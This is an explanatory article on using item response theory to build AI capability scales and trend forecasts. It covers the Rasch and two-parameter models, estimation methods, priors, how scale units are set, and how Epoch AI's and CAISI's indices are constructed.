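# Item response theory for AI capability scales and trend forecasts

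## What is item response theory, and why use it on AI models?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analysing tests. The models use a table of which test takers answered which questions correctly to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, developed the method from the 1950s onwards, and testing organisations use it to build or score exams such as the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL.

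More recently, researchers have applied IRT to AI models instead of students. Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks AI progress), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) all use IRT to compare AI models that took different tests.

### The trouble with benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually a percentage. Scores distinguish AI models only when they fall somewhere in the middle of the range. Two models that both score 0% may differ greatly in ability, and so may two that both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives an example at each end. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,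 although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both do extremely well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

AI models improve so fast that their scores do not stay in the middle of a benchmark's range for long. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this. It counts a benchmark as saturated when its scores cannot reliably distinguish the top models and those models score close to the best result yet observed. For 60 text benchmarks, it compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance alone could produce, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.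 The difference between the age groups is not statistically significant, but the first figure shows that many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years of release. The count of 29 is sensitive to how the index is set up. When Akhtar and colleagues changed its settings, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though their ranking barely changed.

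Once a benchmark saturates, developers move on to a harder one and stop reporting scores on the old one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 major models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. The best models passed 90% on different benchmarks at different times, so the set of benchmarks that still separate them keeps changing. A model from 2020 and one from 2025 often have no benchmark in common, and any they do share may be uninformative.

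Such results fit naturally in a response matrix, a table with AI models as rows and items as columns. An item is one scored question or task, and each cell holds 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction for partial credit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists some typical sizes. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, has 134 rows and 500 columns, and the one for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. On SWE-bench, each row is a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and run code, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold.

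A column can also stand for a whole benchmark, with scores recorded as percentages. Ho and colleagues use this format for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and the tests overlap little. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells hold a score, so about four in five are empty, even after they removed every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Averaging each row of such a table would be misleading, because scoring 60% on hard items can take more ability than scoring 90% on easy ones. IRT deals with this by estimating each item's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, where players and puzzles can have Elo scores on the same scale.

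### Odds, logits and item curves

IRT works with odds rather than percentages. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, 73% gives about 2.7, and 95% gives 19. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, and 95% is about 2.9. Probabilities below 50% have negative logits, so 27% is about −1.

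In the simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, the logit of success is just the ability of the test taker minus the difficulty of the item. With ability written θ and difficulty b, the probability of success is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns logits back into probabilities. An AI model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of succeeding on an item of difficulty 1, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2, and about a 5% chance on an item of difficulty 5. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model succeeds half the time.

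An item curve plots the chance of success on an item against ability. The curve is S-shaped: it starts near 0%, climbs most steeply where ability equals difficulty, and levels off towards 100%. Under the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape, shifted right for harder items and left for easier ones, so the curves never cross. If one AI model is one logit more able than another, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every item, because difficulty cancels out of the comparison. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains, this makes it possible to estimate an AI model's ability from any subset of items whose difficulties are known, provided that the Rasch model fits the data.

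Often it does not fit, because some items separate strong from weak models much more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, written a, that sets how steep its curve is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

If two items are equally difficult but have discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a model one unit above that difficulty has an 88% chance of success on the first and 62% on the second. For a model one unit below, the chances are 12% and 38%. Because the slopes differ, the two curves cross, and a given gap in ability no longer corresponds to the same ratio of odds on every item. When the item is a whole benchmark, the slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The score rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a short range of ability when the tasks are similarly difficult, and more slowly when their difficulty is mixed.

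The extra parameter seems necessary for real AI data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both versions to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting safe or truthful answers as correct. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold across the items within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

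Even a very weak model can guess the right answer to a four-option question about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter model adds a floor c to the curve: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). A fourth parameter can lower the ceiling below 100%, for items that even an excellent model fails because of a wrong answer key or some other fault. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, by one common criterion, adding the floor improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, and adding the ceiling improved it on none. But the models they tested answered in free text, where lucky guesses are unlikely, so the floor may well matter more on multiple-choice tests.

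### Why forecasters like the scale

The two-parameter formula can also be solved for ability. If the item parameters are known, a success rate p corresponds to an ability of θ = b + logit(p)/a. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each correspond to about one unit of ability. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a chart of them over time has to flatten out even if progress doesn't slow down. Ability has no upper limit, so a trend in ability can continue across many generations of benchmarks.

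Item response theory attracts forecasters because it lets them project trends that they couldn't project from scores on a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fit used no dates, and they extended the line to October 2028.

The formula alone does not make ability estimates from a saturated benchmark reliable, though. On a test of 200 questions, going from 198 to 199 correct answers adds 0.7 logits, so one lucky answer can look like substantial progress, and a perfect score corresponds to an infinite ability. Reliable estimates at the top of the scale need harder items that the best models still often fail, plus enough overlap in the response matrix to connect those items with the older ones.

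### What the models assume

Describing each AI model with a single ability value works only if the models differ in just one respect that matters for the test. This assumption is called unidimensionality. If one model is strong at mathematics and weak at coding, and another is the reverse, each beats the other on half of a mixed test, and no single number can express that. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is, strictly speaking, false for AI models. They adopted it to see whether the simplest version of the method would give sensible results.

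Local independence means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. Items that share material can violate this assumption. If five questions refer to the same passage and a model misreads it, the model is likely to fail all five, and an analyst who treats them as five separate pieces of evidence will be too confident in the estimate of the model's ability. A shared prompt template can have the same effect. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, also raise the concern that people may learn as they work through a long test. An AI model that gets each question in a fresh conversation does not have this problem.

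Sijtsma and Junker list one more basic assumption, monotonicity, which means that higher ability never lowers the chance of success. The Rasch model always satisfies it, and the two-parameter model does as long as every item's discrimination is positive.

### From reading tests to language models

Sijtsma and Junker trace the idea back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described a choice between two stimuli as a comparison of their positions on a scale, with random error. In 1952 the psychometrician Frederic Lord applied much the same mathematics to a person answering a test item. His curve already had parameters for difficulty and discrimination, but it used the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

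The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed his model while working on a problem much like that of changing AI benchmarks. Wright tells the story in *Foreword to Probabilistic Models*, largely in Rasch's own words. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils from Copenhagen who had received extra teaching. The pupils had been tested throughout their school years, but they had read harder texts as they improved, so results from different years were not comparable. Rasch supposed that reading ability could be expressed as a number in the same way as length. In January 1952 he tried this out on about 500 schoolchildren, each of whom read two or three of the texts.

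Rasch's model for those reading tests led him to the formula for right and wrong answers. The formula fitted the Raven test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, almost perfectly. It did not fit the intelligence test then used by the Danish military, which mixed groups of items on quite different subjects. The psychologist Børge Prien therefore built a new test from four separate parts, each meant to satisfy the model. Rasch presented the work abroad in 1960. In his paper for the Fourth Berkeley Symposium, a statistics conference, he stressed that such models let the analyst separate the numbers that describe people from the numbers that describe items.

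In the late 1950s the statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic models with a discrimination and a guessing parameter, and he published his full account in 1968 in a textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. The calculations were demanding for the computers of the time, and large testing programmes made little use of IRT before the 1980s.

Machine-learning researchers began using item response theory in the 2010s. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) treated 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, as the test takers and single data points as the items. It also included artificial classifiers, such as one that always succeeds and one that always fails, to check whether the parameters had their intended meaning. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu,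 2016) applied the method to language processing, but calibrated the items on people. Nearly a thousand online workers labelled each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, and a program's score then placed it within that human population. A program with an ability of 1.2 was 1.2 standard deviations above the human average.

Current AI scales mostly don't include human test takers, so their samples are much smaller than those of human exams, which tend to have thousands of test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models and 5,255 items in what they believe is the largest analysis of its kind for safety benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a single safety benchmark, used 81 models and 398 items. With so few models relative to items, estimates of the item parameters easily become unstable.

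An average over human test-takers at least describes a definite population, but the AI models in a response matrix are not a sample from any natural population. In *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo objected that the "population" of AI systems is often arbitrary, and that the ability assigned to one system depends on which others the analyst includes.

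People remember questions they have already seen, so a psychometrician gets only one answer per person and item and has to infer the probability of a correct answer. An AI model with no memory between conversations and some randomness in its output can answer the same question a hundred times. The share of correct answers then estimates the probability directly, with a standard error of at most five percentage points, and an analyst can check whether the probabilities follow the curves that the formula predicts.

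## How are abilities and difficulties estimated, and what sets the units?

To use the Rasch or two-parameter formula, an analyst must first estimate its parameters from a response matrix. Psychometricians call this calibration. The usual approach is to search for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable.

### The likelihood and a small example

Let Y be the result in one cell of the matrix (1 or 0), and let P be the probability of success that the formula gives for that cell. Under local independence, the probability of the whole matrix is a product over its filled cells:

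L = ∏ P^Y (1 − P)^(1 − Y).

A success contributes P and a failure contributes 1 − P. Statisticians call L the joint likelihood when they treat it as a function of all the unknown abilities and difficulties together. Its logarithm is easier to work with, and under the Rasch model it is

log L = Σ [Y(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(θ − b))].

For a given AI model, this is highest at the ability where the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. The same rule holds for each item's difficulty, with successes summed over AI models. A program can therefore start from a guess and correct it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that the program raises its ability estimate for an AI model that did better than predicted, lowers it for one that did worse, adjusts the difficulties in the same way, and repeats.

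Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and an AI model solves two of them. Its estimated ability is the value of θ that satisfies σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 2. The left side is the predicted number of successes, which is 1.5 at θ = 0, 1.99 at θ = 0.78 and 2.00 at θ = 0.80, so the estimate is about 0.80.

The precision of the 0.80 estimate depends on the information in the items. A Rasch item contributes P(1 − P), which is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. A two-parameter item contributes a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability is approximately one divided by the square root of the summed contributions (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). At an ability of 0.80, the chances of success on the three items are 86%, 69% and 45%, so they contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25. The total is 0.58 and the standard error is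 1.31, which gives a wide 95% interval, from about −1.8 to 3.4. With a hundred items at each difficulty and 200 of the 300 solved, the estimate is still 0.80, but the information rises to 58 and the standard error falls to 0.13.

Real benchmarks reach about this precision. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found a median standard error of 0.14 logits. This corresponds to about 0.10 units of information per task, well below the maximum of 0.25, because many tasks were too easy or too hard for a given agent. The standard error is calculated as if the estimated task difficulties were exact, so it leaves out the error in those estimates.

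### Perfect scores and priors

If the AI model solves all three items, the predicted number of successes has to equal 3. No finite ability achieves this, because every increase in θ makes three successes a little more probable. A score of zero sends the estimate to minus infinity. An item that no run solves likewise has no finite difficulty estimate, and Bulut left out 27 such SWE-bench Verified tasks when fitting the two-parameter model. The slope estimate becomes infinite if an item's successes all come from the ablest AI models and its failures all come from the rest, because the best-fitting curve is then a vertical step.

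The common remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the results. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 subtracts θ²/2 from the log-likelihood, which pulls estimates towards zero. The AI model with three successes then gets an ability of 0.93, or 1.89 if the prior's standard deviation is 2. The results make low abilities unlikely, but how high the estimate goes depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

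A prior also changes estimates that were already finite. With a standard deviation of 1, the ability estimate for two successes out of three drops from 0.80 to 0.30, whereas the estimate for 200 out of 300 only drops to 0.79. Machine-learning researchers often penalise large parameter values, which they call regularisation. A penalty on squared values has exactly the same effect as a normal prior.

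### Few AI models, many items

The item difficulties were known in the example, but usually they have to be estimated. The shortage of AI models relative to items then causes a different problem for each estimation method.

Joint estimation maximises L over all abilities and difficulties at once, and with few AI models it exaggerates the differences between them. For example, suppose models A and B attempt 500 items, and 60 are solved only by A and 30 only by B. Under the Rasch model, if exactly one of the two solves an item, the odds that it was A are e^(θ_A − θ_B), whatever the item's difficulty. The estimated ability gap is therefore log(60/30), or 0.69. Joint estimation gives 1.39, twice as much, because it places the difficulty of each of these 90 items halfway between the two abilities, so the gap must double to account for the same results. More items do not help, because each one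 adds another difficulty to estimate.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this kind of bias in 1948. In human testing it affects the difficulties, because each new candidate adds an unknown ability. Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small in practice for benchmarks with more than 100 items, but that applies to the difficulties. The bias in abilities depends on the number of AI models. Under the Rasch model, abilities are exaggerated by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1) for N models, or about 3% with 30 models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Item Response Theory – A Statistical Framework for Educational and Psychological Measurement* that joint and marginal estimation converge as the numbers of test takers and items both grow large.

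Marginal estimation treats the abilities as random draws from a population, usually a normal distribution, and averages the likelihood over that distribution. The standard procedure starts with guessed difficulties and a grid of possible abilities. For each AI model, it calculates how probable each ability on the grid is, given the model's results. It then adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of successes, averaged over those probabilities, matches the observed number. It repeats these two steps until the values settle, and the analyst then estimates each ability with the difficulties held fixed. The difficulty estimates approach the true values as the number of test takers grows, but they may still be imprecise with only 30 AI models. The method also depends on the assumed population distribution, which may fit poorly because AI models tend to come in clusters of closely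 related models.

Bayesian estimation gives every parameter a prior and produces a distribution of plausible values, so uncertainty about the items carries over to the abilities. Sampling from that distribution is slow for large matrices. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution instead. When an item has few results, the prior largely determines its parameter estimates.

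Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of fitting item response models: marginal estimation, Bayesian sampling, variational inference and a neural network. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, so they knew the true abilities and item parameters. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

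Any method estimates difficulties imprecisely when few AI models have been tested. Thirty results carry at most 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 units of information about a difficulty, so its standard error without a prior is at least about 0.37 logits, even if all the abilities are known. The two-parameter model must also estimate a slope from the same thirty results. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item parameters well. In Bulut's own simulations, with 27 or 54 runs on 200 or 500 tasks, estimated difficulties had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. But he generated the data from a model without slopes and then fitted that same model, which made the estimation easier.

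Difficulty estimates become very stable with many more AI models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used variational inference on the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. However, both halves came from the same model families, so this is little evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of AI model. There are also too few frontier models for a calibration of this size.

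### What fixes the origin and the unit

The likelihood cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. To set the zero point, the analyst adds one condition, which can be an average ability or average difficulty of zero, a fixed value for one item or AI model, or a prior centred on zero.

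In the two-parameter model, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Setting the unit therefore requires a second condition, and a common one is that the abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on its public scale.

These conventions affect the size of a reported trend. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and an analyst rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. A gap of one logit becomes half a unit. If the analyst drops the weakest AI models before rescaling, and the rest have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the same gap becomes a full unit, although no AI model has changed. A claim that ability rises by half a unit a year therefore means little unless the reader knows how the unit was set.

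The Rasch model has this problem too. It sets every slope to 1, which makes the unit one logit, but the size of a logit depends on the items. If every item on one test separates AI models twice as sharply as the items on another, and each test is fitted separately, the same gap between two models will be two logits on the first test and one on the second. Published discriminations can also be in different units. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) follows an old convention that multiplies the slope by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in that paper would be 1.702 in the formula used here.

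Some papers report an intercept, d = −ab, in place of the difficulty b, but the order of items by intercept can depend on where the origin is set. For example, if two items have slopes of 1 and 2 and intercepts of 0 and −0.5, the first looks easier. If the origin moves up by one unit, the intercepts become 1 and 1.5, and the second looks easier. The difficulties, 0 and 0.25, both fall by one unit, so their order stays the same. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative intercept as its measure of difficulty, so its ranking of items depends partly on the arbitrary choice of origin.

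### What the Rasch model adds: sum scores and equal intervals

In the three-item example, the equation for ability used the number of items the AI model solved, but not which ones. This holds for any Rasch test with known difficulties. The sum score is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the results give about ability. If an AI model solves two of the three items, the probability that it missed the hardest is 67%, the middle one 24% and the easiest 9%. These probabilities are the same for weak and strong AI models, so knowing which item was missed adds no information about ability.

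These percentages depend only on the difficulties, so an analyst can estimate the difficulties from them without estimating any abilities. This method, called conditional estimation, works only under the Rasch model. The comparison of A and B above used the same idea in reverse; there, the difficulties canceled out.

Under the two-parameter model, an AI model's estimated ability depends on which items it solved, because each success counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If the three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, from easiest to hardest, an AI model that solves the two easier ones gets an ability of 0.50, and one that solves the two harder ones gets 1.91. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that anyone who ranks AI models by plain accuracy is implicitly assuming that the Rasch model holds, and should test whether it does.

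The other special property is the one that lets difficulty cancel when two AI models are compared. Rasch called it specific objectivity. For AI models i and k on the same item,

odds of i / odds of k = e^(θ_i − θ_k).

In the two-parameter model, the exponent becomes a(θ_i − θ_k). A one-unit lead in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on an item with a slope of 0.5 and by 7.4 on an item with a slope of 2. The more able AI model still has the higher odds on both items.

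Specific objectivity supports treating Rasch ability as an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as they do for temperature in degrees Celsius. A forecaster with an interval scale can say that ability rose twice as much in one year as in another. Ratios of abilities have no meaning because the zero is arbitrary, so an AI model at 150 is not 15% more able than one at 130. Two-parameter ability supports the same arithmetic only by convention, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, because the odds of a correct answer rise with ability at a rate that depends on the item.

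Even under the Rasch model, equal intervals in ability are equal differences in the log-odds of success. An analyst could instead write A = e^θ and D = e^b, which makes the odds of success A/D. A linear trend in θ then becomes exponential growth in A. Both versions make the same predictions, so item response data cannot show whether progress is "really" linear or exponential.

A benchmark has these properties only as far as the formula fits its results. Analysts can check part of this fit directly, using success rates from repeated attempts at the same items. Suppose that model A does better on item 2 than model B does on item 1, and that B does better on item 3 than model C does on item 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, A must then do better on item 3 than C does on item 1. If the measured rates contradict this by more than sampling error, no set of abilities and difficulties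 can reproduce them, whatever S-shaped curve the analyst chooses. The ranking may still be sound, but the spacing is not. Passing the check is weaker evidence if the analyst first deleted items that fit poorly, and a benchmark on which AI models mostly recite memorised answers could also pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter model fitted clearly better than the Rasch model by both criteria Bulut used. The two models' ability estimates correlated 0.995, however, so choosing the simpler Rasch model makes little difference to how agents rank. The gaps between the few best agents, which matter most to a forecaster, could still differ between the models.

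### Scores between 0 and 1

Many results are fractions, such as when an AI model solves a task in three of five attempts or assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Takayama and Shimizu include both kinds of result in one two-parameter fit by keeping the likelihood formula and letting Y take any value between 0 and 1. For a probability, this is no longer a true likelihood, but the estimates still make sense as long as the average result follows the item curve. The standard errors need a separate calculation because a reported probability usually fluctuates less than a string of right and wrong answers.

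Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated data. The basic design had 100 AI models and 100 items, and they repeated each condition 100 times. Probabilities alone gave the most precise estimates, and right-or-wrong answers alone gave the least precise. When the sample started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 AI models, adding probabilities from 50 more improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. When the sample started with probabilities, adding right-or-wrong answers made the item parameter estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. The size of these effects depends on the simulation, in which Takayama and Shimizu chose how much the probabilities would vary.

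Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public collections of MMLU results, fitting each of the 57 subjects separately. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,465 model entries, HELM (an evaluation project at Stanford) supplied right-or-wrong answers for 57, and 22 more appeared in both. For those 22, the HELM answers tended to give higher abilities. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring. An AI model that puts 60% on the correct option of every question averages 0.6 on the Leaderboard data but gets every question right on HELM. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the answer, the ability estimates from the two collections came much closer, though not for every AI model and subject. So a joint fit can produce a single number for each AI model even when the two kinds of score measure different things.

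The subjects also differed in how well they separated AI models. The average discrimination, or slope, was 1.93 in high school government and politics and 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had a slope of exactly zero. An item with zero slope has a flat curve, so it has no defined difficulty on the scale. If the slope is just above zero, the estimated difficulty can be very unstable.

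According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Sang Truong and colleagues take another approach to fractional scores, assuming that the scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The method reportedly calibrates items reliably with as few as two test takers. This is possible because a probability carries much more information than a single right or wrong answer, but two AI models provide little evidence of how an item would behave for other models.

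### Fitting very large matrices

Large matrices are also hard for the software to handle. Qu and colleagues developed a faster form of joint estimation for the two-parameter model. To minimise the negative log-likelihood, they replace it at each step with a quadratic function that equals it at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else. Moving towards the quadratic's minimum never makes the fit worse, and finding that minimum is an ordinary least-squares problem. They also keep every slope at zero or above, so that higher ability never lowers the chance of success.

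The new method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative in tests on 2,211 language models and six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 items, with each fit repeated 50 times. mirt, a widely used program for marginal estimation, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. In simulations, the new method was about as accurate as the others or better, while py-irt, a popular program based on variational inference, was much less accurate.

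Qu and colleagues prove that their procedure converges under certain conditions, though not necessarily to the best possible fit, and they do not yet provide error bounds for the parameters. The procedure's speed is most useful for large collections of open-weight models. For a matrix of 30 frontier models, the computation is quick with any method, and a faster one does not change the fact that each item has only 30 results.

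## How do the published AI capability indices work?

The scales that Epoch AI, CAISI and Anthropic publish differ in which results they use, whether an item is a whole benchmark or a single task, and what defines the unit.

### The first Epoch scale

Ho and colleagues took their 1,324 whole-benchmark scores, most of them from 2023 onwards, from Epoch AI's database. Epoch had run five of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with a consistent setup for every AI model. The other scores came from outside sources, where the prompt and scaffold often differed between AI models. If an AI model had several scores on a benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They left out agents built for one particular benchmark because their abilities would have been unrepresentative.

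The formula is the two-parameter model with Epoch's letters: C for ability, D for difficulty and α for the slope. The fit minimises

Σ [score − σ(α(C − D))]² + penalty,

where the penalty discourages large parameter values. This least-squares method counts a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere. If the formula predicts 50% and the AI model scores 45%, the miss is 0.2 logits. If it predicts 99% and the AI model scores 94%, the miss is 1.8 logits, but it adds no more to the sum.

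To set the scale's zero point and unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, the older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so one unit of ability is one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, which predicts a WinoGrande score of 93%, and the original GPT-4 has 1.60, which predicts 83%. Since few people have a feel for these units, Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps between familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

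The error bars in the paper show how far one ability estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. They are not confidence intervals, because the paper states no probability for them. Ho and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few AI models do well on these, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data about as well as the S-curve, so the data do not show which shape is correct. The two versions explained 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the estimated abilities.

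### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its code is public. The index ranks Google's models, among others, and Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit in place of least squares. The formula for the expected score, written μ, is unchanged. The actual score is treated as a random draw from a beta distribution with mean μ and

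standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ)),

where s is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%.

The average of n independent right-or-wrong answers has exactly this spread when n = 1/(4s²), so with s at 0.1, a benchmark counts as about 25 answers, even if it has thousands of questions. This is reasonable, because an AI model can differ from its predicted score for reasons that more questions would not average out, such as training on similar tasks. The beta distribution also makes more use of high and low scores than least squares does. At this noise level, a score near 90% provides roughly two-fifths as much information about ability as one near 50%, compared with about an eighth under least squares.

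A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. The cut-offs can matter because the probability of a score near either end depends on the logarithm of its distance from that end.

The priors for ability and difficulty are flat between −50 and 50 on a raw scale, so they barely affect the estimates. The slopes share a prior whose spread is estimated from all the benchmarks together, so a benchmark with only a few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. The noise levels are estimated in the same way. Requiring the difficulties to add up to zero sets the origin of the raw scale, and requiring the slopes to multiply to one sets its unit.

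A sampling program then draws 4,000 plausible sets of values for all the parameters. In each set, a linear conversion puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Claude) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Claude).

The published ECI of an AI model is the average over the draws, and its interval covers the middle 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval, because every draw puts them at the same values. Uncertainty about the anchors appears in the intervals of all the other AI models. If the raw gap between the anchors were 5% too small, for example, an AI model at 170 would be about 2 points too high.

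With a flat prior, nothing would limit how high the ability estimate could go for an AI model whose scores were all close to 100%. An AI model therefore needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, although once it qualifies, all its scores count. The 2025 paper required only four scores, whatever their values.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of different slopes with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

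| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Going from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.77 logits, and dividing that by the slope gives 35 ECI points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. A lead of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

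Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an AI model's value can change even if its own scores do not. In one Epoch AI dataset, with 147 AI models and 39 benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 144.3. In another, it has 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Both fits put the anchors at 130 and 150. Comparisons of ECI values should therefore use a single fit.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, and the cybersecurity index adds others. All three are scaled to match the general index, so a mathematics ECI of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

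### CAISI's scale of single tasks

CAISI runs its own tests, so it has a result for every task. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It chose the Rasch model because it is simple and predicts well. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some are not public, such as PortBench, in which an AI model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

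In a plain Rasch fit, a benchmark with 500 tasks would have far more influence than one with 30. CAISI instead gives equal weight to its five domains and to the benchmarks within each domain. Two of its mathematics benchmarks have 30 and 58 problems, so if each benchmark's weight is spread evenly over its problems, a problem on the shorter one counts almost twice as much. Abstract reasoning has as much influence as software engineering because the weights reflect CAISI's judgement about what general ability should include.

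An agent's success also depends on how long it may work, so CAISI gives all AI models the same basic scaffold and a fixed budget. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how it counts tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

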